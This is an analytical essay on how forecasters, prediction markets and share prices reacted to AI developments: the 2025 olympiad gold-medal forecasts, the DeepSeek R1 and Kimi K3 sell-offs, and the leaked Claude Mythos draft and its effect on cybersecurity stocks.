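Yudkowsky thought gold was twice as likely as Christiano did, so the result surprised him by one bit less. Christiano had agreed in advance to give him one bit of credit if an AI won gold. If none had, Christiano would have received only an eighth of a bit, because the two had given that outcome similar probabilities, 92 percent and 84 percent. Christiano also warned that neither of them had thought about the question very carefully.

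Small changes in a question's wording also affected the degree of surprise. Before the 2025 contest, Christiano wrote on Manifold that he would have said 10 percent instead of 8 if companies had been allowed to try that year's problems until the end of December. A forecast of 10 percent would have reduced his surprise to 3.32 bits.

### Date or forecaster?

The result was 4.29 bits more surprising under the superforecasters' 2022 forecast than under Manifold's price on July 12, 2025. Manifold's price from early 2022 can be used to roughly separate the effect of the date from that of the forecaster. The superforecasters were already 4.12 bits behind the traders in 2022, and the traders' surprisal fell by only 0.17 bits over the next three years. By this calculation, 96 percent of the 4.29-bit gap comes from the forecaster.

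The Manifold price is weak evidence for this, though. A trader commenting on Christiano's post had just pushed it down from 58 to 40 percent. If the calculation starts from 58 percent instead, Manifold's traders were 0.37 bits more surprised at the later date than at the earlier one. Traders also complained that it wasn't worth tying up their play money until 2025, so few had a reason to correct a bad price. The superforecasters left no updated forecast from 2025, and three more years of news would probably have changed their estimate a lot.

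The cleanest comparison is within the tournament, where everyone answered the same question in the same year. The superforecasters were 1.90 bits more surprised than the AI experts. The experts also made better forecasts for three other AI tests whose results are now known. Across all four tests, the superforecasters assigned the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the experts 24.6 percent. But the two groups were almost equally accurate across the tournament's 38 resolved questions, which also covered energy and weapons.

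A later forecast isn't always better. Someone who adopted Manifold's price in early 2025 and then ignored the news would have had 0.29 bits of surprise in July, while a trader who followed the price down to 45 percent would have had 1.15 bits.

The market's rules may have caused some of that fall. In early 2025, traders complained on Manifold that the wording was unclear, and the market's price had drifted away from those of other markets on the same contest. Christiano later posted detailed conditions, including that someone had to build the AI before July 15. But traders had also lost confidence in a gold medal. The market on the 2025 contest, which had clear rules from the start, had fallen from near 70 percent to 44 percent by July 1.

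### What the silver medal had already revealed

Outsiders had learned much of the news a year earlier, in July 2024, when Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 systems solved four of that year's six problems and scored 28 points, enough for silver. An online article reported the silver-medal result early and then disappeared, and the price on Manifold rose by 20 percentage points. Google's announcement added another 30. The leak accounted for two fifths of the rise, even though traders weren't sure the article was right.

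Google's systems were close to gold by one measure, since four complete solutions would have won gold in three of the ten years before 2025. But people had first translated the problems into Lean, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. The systems also failed both problems in combinatorics, the math of counting and arranging things. An outsider could reasonably conclude that a specialized system might soon win gold. The silver medal was much weaker evidence that a general language model could do so in ordinary language and within the time limit.

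Evidence about how well language models could do olympiad math was mixed in the spring of 2025. Leading models scored under 5 percent on the USAMO, a US contest with the same format, according to a paper that a trader cited on Manifold. Within weeks, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25 percent. In May, Google announced that Deep Think, a version of Gemini that reasons for longer, had solved one of the contest's medium-hard problems.

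Google said little about AlphaProof, which was slight evidence against a gold medal. Traders also had to consider whether anyone would enter and report a score. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), pointed out that a team with poor results could withdraw without anyone knowing it had taken part.

Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025), written just before the contest, gave AlphaProof a 70 percent chance of gold if Google released its results. The analyst expected much less of language models, giving a 60 percent chance that at least one would solve three problems and a 5 percent chance that one would produce a creative solution or solve problem 3 or problem 6, which are usually the hardest.

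Both companies' models then solved problem 3. Taken literally, Epoch's forecast implied 4.3 bits of surprise. Yet in August the same analyst argued in Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the gold medals revealed little about what AI could do. The analyst had used a problem's place in the exam to estimate its difficulty, but problem 3 was unusually easy that year. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rated it 25 on his difficulty scale, while AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 the year before. Problem 6, which neither model solved, was rated 50. The analyst did learn something about reliability, because the models had produced five complete proofs with only one submission for each.

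Christiano had expected to learn more from a gold medal. In 2022 he wrote that one might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 percent. He and the Epoch analyst could both have been right, because much of that increase should have happened before July 2025. He had seen the silver medal by then, and shortly before the contest he wrote that public progress in AI math had been near the 90th percentile of his expectations.

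Readers of *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, a discussion on LessWrong, also disagreed about what was surprising. One said the headline result "was obviously going to happen," although Manifold's play-money market had implied only a 45 percent chance of gold on July 12. Another had been fairly confident that Google would get there first, so OpenAI's announcement was a large update for him.

### Insiders who didn't know

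Noam Brown, one of o1's researchers, also worked on OpenAI's Olympiad model. On the day of the announcement, he wrote that people at a leading laboratory usually know what the best models can do months before anyone else. This time, he said, the techniques were so new that the result "was a surprise even to many researchers at OpenAI." Those researchers would normally count as insiders, but they knew much less than the three people at the center of the project.

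Alexander Wei led the work, with help from Brown and Sheryl Hsu. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Wei said the ideas had started to come together about six months earlier and the final push took two months. Colleagues were skeptical of his technique at first. Evidence that the model was improving at tasks whose answers are hard to check excited the team, but some colleagues remained skeptical.

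About two months before the contest, Brown offered to bet another OpenAI researcher that their model would win gold. The colleague said there was "really no chance," but named odds of two to one against, which implies a probability of up to one third. He then declined because he didn't want to bet against the team. His remark and his odds imply very different amounts of surprise. The result gave him 1.58 bits if his probability was one third, but 5.64 bits if "no chance" meant 2 percent, which is more than it gave the superforecasters of 2022.

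Even one third was lower than the probability Manifold's traders gave to gold, which was near one half, but he was betting on OpenAI's model alone, while they were betting on any company's success. If he gave OpenAI a 30 percent chance and Google an independent 30 percent, he should have given 51 percent to at least one of them winning gold, about the same as the traders.

The team wasn't certain either. Hsu said that a month or two before the exam, the model still had to improve quite a bit. Wei thought they had a strong chance, but that it would depend on the problems. The model was weaker at hard combinatorics, and the team couldn't know how much of it the exam would contain.

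Once the problems were available, even the three team members learned the result at different times. OpenAI started the first session at about one in the morning. Brown went to bed, while Hsu kept the systems running and Wei read the model's partial work and checked its proofs by hand. Brown said he couldn't follow the proofs but could get some idea of the model's progress from its wording, because it often wrote "good" when it was confident and used many question marks when it wasn't. The outside graders could judge whether a proof was correct without knowing how OpenAI had trained the model, while a skeptical colleague might know about the technique but not the score.

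Some people outside OpenAI also had partial information. Olympiad officials met on July 16 with the companies cooperating on testing, which did not include OpenAI. Before Google announced its own gold medal, The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) had reported rumors of it, and OpenAI had already shown that a language model could earn one.

Wei's expectations changed more than most. In 2021, when he was a doctoral student, his adviser had him predict AI's progress in math by July 2025. He guessed that the best model would score 30 percent on the MATH test, which is far easier than the Olympiad, and thought everyone else was too optimistic. In his first week at OpenAI he still considered a gold medal in 2025 "really unlikely."

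## When public news is priced late: DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

People who forecast the Olympiad gave probabilities, but investors leave only prices, which can take weeks to react to public news. On January 27, 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost 17 percent of its market value, nearly $600 billion. Kahn (2025), in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*, traced the sell-off to two models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory. DeepSeek had already launched the newer one, R1, a week earlier, and had published the training cost of the older one, V3, around Christmas.

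### What specialists knew by January 21

DeepSeek's paper on V3 put the training cost at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800s at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The figure covered only the final training run and left out earlier research and experiments, but it was still very low. Understanding AI cites an industry estimate of about 30 million chip-hours for the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which was not obviously a better model.

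People who followed AI noticed DeepSeek but weren't alarmed. The technology newsletter Stratechery described it as a big story in tech "since the holidays." Timothy B. Lee, who writes Understanding AI, recalled that V3 "wasn't seen as a major bombshell." Several companies had already released impressive open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, though these were not quite as good as the best closed models.

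R1 was a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on math and science tests. DeepSeek launched it on January 20 with open weights and charged about one twenty-seventh of o1-preview's price for the same amount of text. The next day Ben Thompson, Stratechery's author, wrote about how DeepSeek had trained it, and mentioned the low cost and what it might mean for US controls on chip exports. On January 27 Thompson admitted he had "totally failed to anticipate" the broader implications of the news.

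A careful reader could therefore have known the model's abilities, method, price and approximate training cost by January 21, the first day of US trading after the launch. Prices moved mainly between January 24 and January 27, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026). An event study covering only the first trading day would have missed most of the reaction.

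### Why prices waited

One explanation is that most investors weren't paying attention. *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) tracked posts about DeepSeek in 17 communities on the social network. Discussion rose slightly after January 20 among AI researchers, computer scientists, engineers and a general AI group. Communities further from the subject stayed mostly quiet until January 27.

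Huynh and colleagues also estimated how often people who followed nobody already discussing DeepSeek began to post about it. On January 27, that rate was 19 times higher than in a quiet period among AI researchers and 342 times higher among economists. The increase was proportionally smaller for AI researchers because they already talked about DeepSeek more. Bluesky users aren't fund managers, but Google searches followed a similar course. Zhao's preliminary draft, *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (2025), reports that US searches for DeepSeek jumped on the launch date, climbed all week and peaked on January 28.

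Thompson compared the episode to Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, whose advanced Chinese-made chip shocked Washington in September 2023, although specialists had known for a year that its manufacturer could make such chips. But Thompson was following R1 closely and still didn't foresee how investors would react, so some of the delay may have come from working out the consequences of facts people already knew.

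Investors may also have needed time to check DeepSeek's claims, since the company had reported its own costs. Anyone could have done part of this work in December, using the V3 paper. Thompson took from it the amount of training text, the computing needed for each piece of text and the speed of the chips. He calculated that the run would have taken about 0.7 million chip-hours at full speed, so DeepSeek's reported 2.8 million was plausible. Testing R1 itself had to wait until January 20, and Taboga notes that outside analyses had circulated before prices moved. On the day of the crash, Willison (2025), in *The impact of competition and DeepSeek on Nvidia*, discussed one widely praised essay, Jeffrey Emanuel's "The Short Case for Nvidia Stock." But analysts were still disputing DeepSeek's costs days later, so investors evidently didn't wait for the question to be settled.

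A third possibility is that the price wasn't late, because there was fresh news that weekend. More than a million people downloaded DeepSeek's app, and on Sunday, January 26, it overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US download chart. Monday was the first chance to trade on that. Investors could learn very little from a download chart about how many chips it takes to train a model, but they may have learned something about one another. A fund manager who had worried about V3 since December had little to gain from selling until other investors worried too. Once the app topped the chart, she could assume that they had all heard of DeepSeek. This would fit the timing well, though no one has shown that investors reasoned this way.

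Lee doubted that DeepSeek caused the crash. In Understanding AI, he suggested that someone had tipped off traders about Donald Trump's plan for tariffs on chips made in Taiwan, which Trump announced later that Monday. Lee said he couldn't prove this. Nvidia's shares didn't fall again after the announcement, which is consistent with traders already knowing about the tariffs, but also with traders thinking them unimportant.

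The pattern of losses counts against the tariff explanation. AMD also relies on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, but its shares fell only 6 percent, against Nvidia's 17. The Milwaukee Independent reported that most US stocks rose that day and that the losses were concentrated in companies linked to AI. Zhao looked at January 21 to 28 and adjusted for general market movements. AI developers and their hardware suppliers lost 4.6 percent on average, while companies that had discussed generative AI on earnings calls gained about 1.2 percent relative to companies that hadn't. Cheaper AI would help its users and could hurt its suppliers, whereas a tariff leak would explain only the suppliers' losses. When Zhao repeated the comparison using talk of tariffs instead of talk of AI, the effect disappeared, although that test excluded the chip companies Lee was writing about.

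Slow attention is the explanation that fits the most evidence, and the app's popularity probably brought the reaction forward to that Monday. There is no good way to divide Nvidia's 17 percent fall among the explanations. Many professionals also thought the reaction was wrong. *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff* (Confino, 2025) reported the view that it was "overdone."

### Kimi K3 moved prices within a day

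Moonshot AI, another Chinese laboratory, launched Kimi K3 on Thursday, July 16, 2026. On Friday, shares in its competitor Zhipu (Z.ai) fell as much as 30 percent in Hong Kong, the company's largest one-day decline, according to Tolomia (2026).

K3 was less secret before its launch than investors who remembered R1 might have expected of a shock this large. *Kimi K3 Arrives Q3 with 2.5 Trillion Parameters*, published by AI Explorer, repeated a rumor from the spring that correctly gave the quarter but slightly understated the size, since K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. The newsletter Tahoor reports that a promotional page for a "K3 launch" appeared on Moonshot's developer site on July 14 and was gone within hours, and that an official teaser video followed two days later. Neither source is strong, but the Financial Times also reported before the launch that K3 was due within days. Wallstreetcn,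 a Chinese financial news service, relayed the Financial Times report at 5:58 p.m., after the Hong Kong market had closed.

The Financial Times report included a good forecast of K3's abilities. According to PYMNTS's *China's Moonshot Challenges Anthropic With a Bigger, Cheaper Model*, the report said K3 would probably beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on mainstream tests but trail Claude Fable 5. K3 did beat Opus 4.8 on coding and general agent tests, and it ranked below Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. A reader who gave the forecast an 80 percent chance of being right would have had 0.32 bits of surprise left at launch. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) suggests that many specialists hadn't read the forecast or hadn't believed it.

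Axios also warned that K3 had been available for only hours, and that developers couldn't run it on their own machines until Moonshot released the weights on July 27, but investors sold anyway. R1's weights were available from the first day, yet investors took a week to react. This makes it less likely that the delay in 2025 came mainly from checking the claims, though investors who remembered R1 may have decided not to wait the second time.

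Some of the selling may have come before the launch. Taboga finds that Zhipu's shares fell 35.1 percent from Wednesday's close to Friday's close. If they fell at most 30 percent on Friday, they must have fallen at least 7 percent on Thursday. Part of Thursday's fall could have been a response to the leaked page or the newspaper report.

### The two reactions compared

Marco Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compared the two episodes in October 2026. His figures are simple changes in closing prices. He didn't adjust them for movements in the wider market or try to isolate the part that either model caused.

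| Share, index or future | DeepSeek R1, January 24–27, 2025 | Kimi K3, July 15–17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX index of chip companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| Zhipu | No figure | −35.1% |
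| MiniMax | No figure | −17.1% |
| OpenAI (pre-IPO futures) | No figure | −5.0% |

The R1 column covers one day of trading, from the close on Friday, January 24, 2025, to the close on Monday, while the K3 column covers two. The OpenAI figure comes from futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, where thin trading can make prices unreliable.

The broad US indexes fell by almost the same amount after both launches, but different companies took the largest losses. Taboga attributes the difference to what investors learned about costs from each launch. DeepSeek seemed to have built a leading model with far less computing power than anyone had planned for. If others could do the same, they might buy fewer chips, which was bad news for Nvidia and related companies.

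K3 gave investors no similar reason to expect lower spending on chips. Running one standard set of tests cost $2,437 with K3 and $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol, but only $712 with Zhipu's GLM-5.2. An analyst quoted in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* (Ji and Pedone, 2026) said K3 "doesn't really change anything" about the economics of computing, because running it well takes Nvidia equipment costing $4 million to $6 million per rack.

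K3 was mainly a new competitor. Before it arrived, GLM-5.2 had the highest score of any open-weight model on a widely used index, and MiniMax's M3 was the only open model that accepted both images and video. The Standard's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 debut seen as AI's next DeepSeek Moment* reports that Goldman Sachs also linked the two companies' losses to worries about prices and about how long any Chinese model could stay in the lead. Shares of Alibaba and Tencent, which have strong AI laboratories but can also make money from other businesses, barely moved.

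This account is plausible, but the table isn't enough to test it fully. Zhipu and MiniMax have no share prices for January 2025, so nobody can say whether R1 would have hurt them as badly. The comparison is better for Nvidia, which appears in both columns.

Taboga warns that other major news affected prices in both windows. Companies were reporting earnings in both, and in July 2026 investors were also reassessing chip shares and reacting to renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Because other news could have pushed prices up or down, he says the losses generally can't even be treated as upper limits on the models' effects. Fortune (2026) reported that chip shares were already falling when K3 appeared. TSMC lost 7 percent that Friday despite a 77 percent rise in quarterly operating profit. Nvidia was down only 1.2 percent at 2 p.m., so unless it fell sharply in the last two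 hours, much of its 4.6 percent loss came on Thursday.

Zhipu's shares were already volatile before K3. Caixin's *AI Stocks Zhipu, MiniMax Slide as Lock-Up Expirations Near* (2026) reported that they had dropped 45 percent from their peak in the two weeks to June 12. Ten days later they rose by as much as 40 percent. Few of the company's shares were available to trade, which exaggerates price movements. FT Chinese's *From scarcity to execution* reported that early investors were due to become free to sell another 25.7 million shares on July 8, eight days before K3. A 35 percent fall in two days is still very large for such a stock, but less remarkable than it would be for Nvidia.

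### What a price can say about a model

An investor could have sold Nvidia shares on January 27 without being surprised that day by R1's abilities. She might have accepted on January 20 that R1 matched o1, but decided only a week later that it threatened chip sales. Many investors probably did learn how good R1 was the weekend before the crash, which is how the crash is often explained.

Even for the claim about chip sales, a researcher can't tell how far beliefs moved from the fall in Nvidia's share price alone. Suppose investors had thought there was a 10 percent chance that AI would need far fewer chips than they had planned for. If they thought this would cut Nvidia's value by 40 percent, a 17 percent fall means they raised that chance to 51 percent. If they thought it would cut the value by only 25 percent, the same fall means they raised it to 76 percent.

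A price can stay flat after news because investors expected the news or thought it unimportant, or because they haven't yet noticed it or thought it through. With R1, many investors may not yet have noticed it or thought it through. Anyone who concluded from Nvidia's price on the evening of January 21 that R1 was priced in would have been proved wrong within a week.

Prices are more informative about which businesses investors think a model will help or hurt. In January 2025, chip stocks fell while most US stocks rose, which is good evidence that investors had changed their minds about AI and not about the whole economy. These price moves don't show whether investors were right. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Taboga attributes this partly to people using much more AI because it became cheaper, which Microsoft's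 chief executive, Satya Nadella, had predicted on the day of the crash.

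## A leaked draft moves share prices: Claude Mythos, 2026

Investors reacted to DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3 after those models launched, but cybersecurity shares fell eleven days before Anthropic planned to announce Claude Mythos, because of a blog post the company had published by accident.

In *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, published by Fortune on Thursday, March 26, Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic had left a draft post about a new model, Claude Mythos, publicly accessible. Anthropic's blog software made every uploaded file public unless a user changed the setting, and nobody had changed it for many files. Alexandre Pauwels, a Cambridge security researcher who reviewed the material for Fortune, found close to 3,000 unpublished files that anyone could have opened. Many were leftover images and logos, but others concerned an employee's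 parental leave and a private retreat for European chief executives.

Anthropic blamed "human error" and closed the store to the public after Fortune contacted it. The explanation is believable because a company staging a leak would have had little reason to include the parental leave file. Anthropic also confirmed that it was testing a new model with early customers, and called the model "a step change" and its most capable so far. Fortune's article is timestamped 10:27 p.m. New York time, hours after the stock market closed, so investors could first trade on it on Friday, March 27.

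Anthropic's staff had had access to the model for a month by then. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, had separately found the draft. The draft was technically public before Fortune wrote about it, but there is no sign that traders had found it. That Thursday, shares in the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike rose 1.8 percent and those of its competitor Palo Alto Networks rose 2.0 percent, according to Stoculator's *CrowdStrike Holdings, Inc. (CRWD) NASDAQ* (2026) and *Palo Alto Networks, Inc. (PANW) NASDAQ* (2026). WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 3/26/2026* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 fell 1.7 percent that day, the worst for US stocks since the war with Iran began.

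### What the draft gave away

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, together with Project Glasswing, a program that gave selected organizations access to the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. The leaked draft had already contained much of the announcement's outline but almost none of its detail.

| Subject | Leaked draft, March 26 | Announcement, April 7 |
|---|---|---|
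| Name | Claude Mythos, in a new "Capybara" tier above Opus | Claude Mythos Preview |
| General performance | "Dramatically higher scores" than Opus 4.6 | 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs |
| Cybersecurity | "Far ahead of any other AI model" | 83.1% on the CyberGym test, and thousands of newly found vulnerabilities |
| Who gets access | Organizations that could use it to defend their software | About 50 organizations, including Apple, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks |
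| General release | Not ready yet | No plan to release this version |

The test scores come from Benzinga's *Anthropic's Mythos Triggers Cybersecurity Race* (2026). Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay by Bruce Schneier and David Lie, lists some of the vulnerabilities Mythos found, including a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. Mythos also turned vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser into 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous flagship model had managed two. A reader of the leaked draft could have expected strong results of this kind, but not the size of that gap.

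Schneier and Lie weren't sure how much these examples proved. Anthropic had not published how often Mythos wrongly flagged code as flawed, and the security company Aisle had reproduced many of the examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone could use. Someone who read only the announcement might have overestimated Mythos's lead.

In April, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, although it hoped to release models of the same class widely once it had new safeguards. Until then, a customer who had read "not yet ready" in March could reasonably have expected to buy the model a little later. In June, Anthropic released a version that it had blocked from cybersecurity tasks, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

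### How far to trust a company's own draft

A reader of a leaked document has to judge whether the company wrote it and whether its claims are true. Anthropic immediately confirmed that it wrote the draft, whereas nobody ever produced the Q* letter. The draft would have been strong evidence even if Anthropic had refused to comment, because a forger would have needed to plant it in Anthropic's storage.

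Anthropic's confirmation had been in Fortune's article since Thursday night, but on Friday the bank Berenberg told clients that there was "no official confirmation from Anthropic," according to London South East, a website for investors.

The second question is harder, because the draft was advertising. Anthropic wrote it for the public, whereas OpenAI's staff presumably wrote the internal document behind the Strawberry story for one another. A company might call almost any new flagship "by far the most powerful AI model we've ever developed." The draft's warnings about danger could also be advertising, since a model that is too dangerous to release sounds impressive. One reader of Schneier's blog dismissed them as marketing and compared them to what OpenAI had said about GPT-2 in 2019.

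Suppose a reader thinks there is a 0.10 probability that Anthropic's next model is far ahead of every competitor in cybersecurity. She thinks Anthropic would write that in a draft with probability 0.90 if it were true and 0.15 if the model were only somewhat better. If she knows the draft is genuine, it has a likelihood ratio of 6 and should raise her probability to 0.40. She can be sure that Anthropic made the claim, but she still has to judge whether it is true.

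Suppose she instead gets the same claim from an anonymous person who says he has seen the draft. She thinks there is an even chance that he made the story up, and that if he did, he would certainly have chosen the dramatic version. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.7, and her probability rises only to 0.16. The confirmed draft should bring her close to certainty about the simpler claim that Anthropic has a new model it considers its best, but the tip might not.

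Stronger evidence for the draft's claims about cybersecurity came in June. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) reported that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly secure government systems, and that it had identified vulnerabilities within hours. The source, an anonymous US official, added that this didn't mean Mythos could exploit the vulnerabilities in that time. Senator Mark Warner had already given a more alarming account at a hearing on June 11, saying the head of the National Security Agency had told him that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems." The official didn't confirm that Mythos had broken into any systems.

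### The fall on March 27

Bloomberg linked Friday's losses in cybersecurity shares to the Fortune report, according to PYMNTS's *Concerns About AI Model Capabilities Drive Down Cybersecurity Stocks*. Maliarenko, writing for the investment site Oninvest while the market was still open, reported much larger losses than the closing prices show.

| Share, fund or index | Change at the close | Larger fall quoted during the day |
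|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | −5.9% | −7.8% |
| Palo Alto Networks | −6.0% | −8.2% |
| Zscaler | Down more than 5% | −9.5% |
| Cloudflare | −3.4% | −4.8% |
| Global X Cybersecurity ETF | −4.5% | −6.1% |
| S&P 500 | −1.7% | Not given |
| Nasdaq composite | −2.1% | Not given |

The closing figures for Zscaler, Cloudflare and the exchange-traded fund (ETF) of cybersecurity shares come from Bloomberg, as relayed in VPNCentral's *Cybersecurity stocks slide after report says Anthropic is testing a more powerful*. The fund closed at its lowest level since November 2023. Inflated figures were still appearing on April 7, when Webull's *Anthropic Locks Down Claude Mythos Over Hack Risk* put CrowdStrike's March fall at 7 percent.

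The whole market fell that Friday. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the S&P 500 had finished its fifth losing week in a row, as investors worried that the war would keep Gulf oil and gas off the market and push up inflation. Subtracting the index's 1.7 percent fall leaves a drop of about 4.2 percent for CrowdStrike, 4.3 percent for Palo Alto Networks and 2.8 percent for the fund. This adjustment assumes that cybersecurity shares normally rise and fall by as much as the index does.

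Starting the event window one day earlier removes most of the effect. From Wednesday's close to Friday's, CrowdStrike lost 4.2 percent and the S&P 500 lost 3.4 percent, a difference of less than one percentage point. Thursday's close is the better starting point, because Fortune published after it. But CrowdStrike rose on Thursday while the market fell, so part of its drop on Friday may have been a delayed reaction to the market's decline.

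CrowdStrike's shares were also volatile before the first reports on Mythos. They fell by more than 4 percent on three of the ten trading days up to March 26, and the loss on March 27 was only slightly larger than the largest of those. The best evidence that the leak mattered is that shares in several cybersecurity companies fell together, and by much more than the market, on the first morning after the story.

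Cybersecurity shares had also dropped sharply a month earlier. SecurityWeek's *Claude’s New AI Vulnerability Scanner Sends Cybersecurity Shares Plunging* attributed the fall to Anthropic's February 20 announcement of Claude Code Security, a tool that scans software for vulnerabilities. CrowdStrike lost 9.8 percent on the following Monday alone, then regained all of it within eight trading days. Share prices probably already reflected some fear of AI when the Mythos draft leaked.

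Analysts disagreed with investors who sold security stocks over the leak. Berenberg thought the abilities in the draft were "not new in principle," since Claude already had security features. According to Kumaresan (2026), in *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble*, the investment bank Stephens argued that a model like Mythos might increase cyber threats rather than reduce the need for protection. If so, the draft could be accurate and still be good news for CrowdStrike.

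### What the April prices imply

Palo Alto Networks was back above its pre-leak price by March 31 and CrowdStrike by April 1. On the day of the announcement, CrowdStrike rose 6.2 percent and Palo Alto Networks 4.9 percent. The next day, April 8, they gained another 0.8 and 2.3 percent. AlphaStreet's *CrowdStrike Holdings Shares Jump 5.3%* (2026) gave a much larger gain for CrowdStrike that day, based on an intraday price.

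Under the partial-anticipation rule, confirmation should move a share by (1−p) times the full effect of the news, where p is the probability investors gave it just beforehand. Suppose the leak raised the probability that Anthropic had a dangerous new model from 0.10 to 0.95. CrowdStrike fell 4.2 percentage points more than the market, which would then be 85 percent of the full effect. The full effect would be 4.9 percent, with about 0.2 percent left for April 7. If investors had started at 0.50 because of what they saw in February, the full effect would be 9.3 percent, with about 0.5 percent left.

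Investors may have cared more about whether Mythos was far ahead of its competitors. If the leak raised the probability they gave this from 0.10 to only 0.40, as it did for the reader of the draft, the full effect of such a lead on CrowdStrike's share price would be a fall of 13.9 percent, and the shares should have fallen another 8.3 percent when Anthropic proved the lead.

CrowdStrike's shares rose instead, which no value of p can explain. If a claim lowers a company's share price when it becomes more likely, confirming the claim can't raise the price. Investors must have learned something else from the April announcement, or other news must have moved the shares.

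The announcement did contain other news. Anthropic named CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks as partners, so investors could start to see them as beneficiaries of the model. The company also withheld Mythos from the public, which made it less likely that criminals would soon use it. Stocktwits' *CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Stocks Surge* attributed the rise to the partnership and noted that it was CrowdStrike's best day in more than six months. But JPMorgan had also named Palo Alto Networks its top pick in the industry, which could explain part of that company's gain.

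Some people at CrowdStrike would not have been surprised. In *Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), published on the day of the announcement, the company wrote that it had evaluated the model's security implications. Its evaluators therefore had access before investors learned about the partnership, and perhaps before the leak. If they had access before the leak, they knew more about Mythos on March 27 than the people selling CrowdStrike shares.

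The gains didn't last. On Thursday, April 9, CrowdStrike fell 7.5 percent, Palo Alto Networks 3.9 percent and Zscaler 11.4 percent, even though the broad market rose. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* cited reports that attributed the drop to the Mythos announcement, by then two days old. Snowflake, which mainly sells data software, lost 11.8 percent, so the selling wasn't limited to security companies. CrowdStrike, a partner in Project Glasswing, fell further than SentinelOne, which CRN did not list as a partner.

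Solving the rule for p gives an answer that depends almost entirely on when the window closes. The table below starts from the April 6 close, assumes investors gave the news a probability of 0.10 before the leak, and doesn't adjust for the wider market.

| Window closes | CrowdStrike | Implied p after the leak | Palo Alto Networks | Implied p after the leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | +6.2% | Impossible | +4.9% | Impossible |
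| April 8 | +7.0% | Impossible | +7.3% | Impossible |
| April 9 | −1.0% | 0.87 | +3.1% | Impossible |
| April 10 | −4.9% | 0.59 | −3.8% | 0.65 |
| April 13 | +0.9% | Impossible | +0.3% | Impossible |

"Impossible" means that the formula gives a number below 0 or above 1. A researcher who happened to choose April 10 would get plausible and similar answers for both companies, and might conclude that investors had thought the draft about 60 percent likely to be true. The same researcher would not have got this result with one more trading day.

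Investors had almost certainly priced in the existence of a powerful new Anthropic model before April 7, because Anthropic had confirmed it in March. The share prices add little evidence for this, because investors hadn't settled whether the model was good or bad for security companies and seem to have changed their minds several times in two weeks. The investment firm ARK Invest later called Project Glasswing a "tailwind" for the industry.

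By May 15, CrowdStrike's shares were 51 percent above their last close before the leak, and Palo Alto Networks' were 55 percent above theirs. Other news during those seven weeks makes it impossible to say how much Mythos contributed to these gains. An investor who sold CrowdStrike at the close on March 27, correctly believing that Anthropic had a powerful new model, missed a 61 percent rise.

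## Bond and stock prices around dozens of releases

The estimated effect of Claude Mythos on CrowdStrike's share price changed each time the window was extended by a day. Economists try to get around this problem with event studies that line up price changes from many releases, with each release on day zero, and average them. A bank failure or a surprising inflation report will affect prices in some of the windows. But if such events are unrelated to AI releases, they should push prices up about as often as down and mostly cancel out.

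Leaks make it harder for the researcher to decide how wide the window should be. Suppose each release carries news that eventually lowers the yield on a long-term government bond by 10 basis points, or a tenth of a percentage point. (A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer gets by holding it until the government repays it, and it falls when the price rises.) The yield falls by only 2 basis points on release day. Some of the other 8 come during the fifteen trading days before, because of leaks, and the rest come over the fifteen trading days afterward, as investors work out what the news means.

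Suppose also that unrelated news typically moves the yield by 6 basis points a day. Over 31 trading days, these random moves add up to about 33 basis points (6 times the square root of 31), so nobody could pick out a 10-point effect from one release. An average over 30 releases with separate windows does much better:

| Window | Effect captured | Typical error of the average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
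| Release day only | 2 points | 1.1 points | 1.8 |
| 15 trading days either side | 10 points | 6.1 points | 1.6 |
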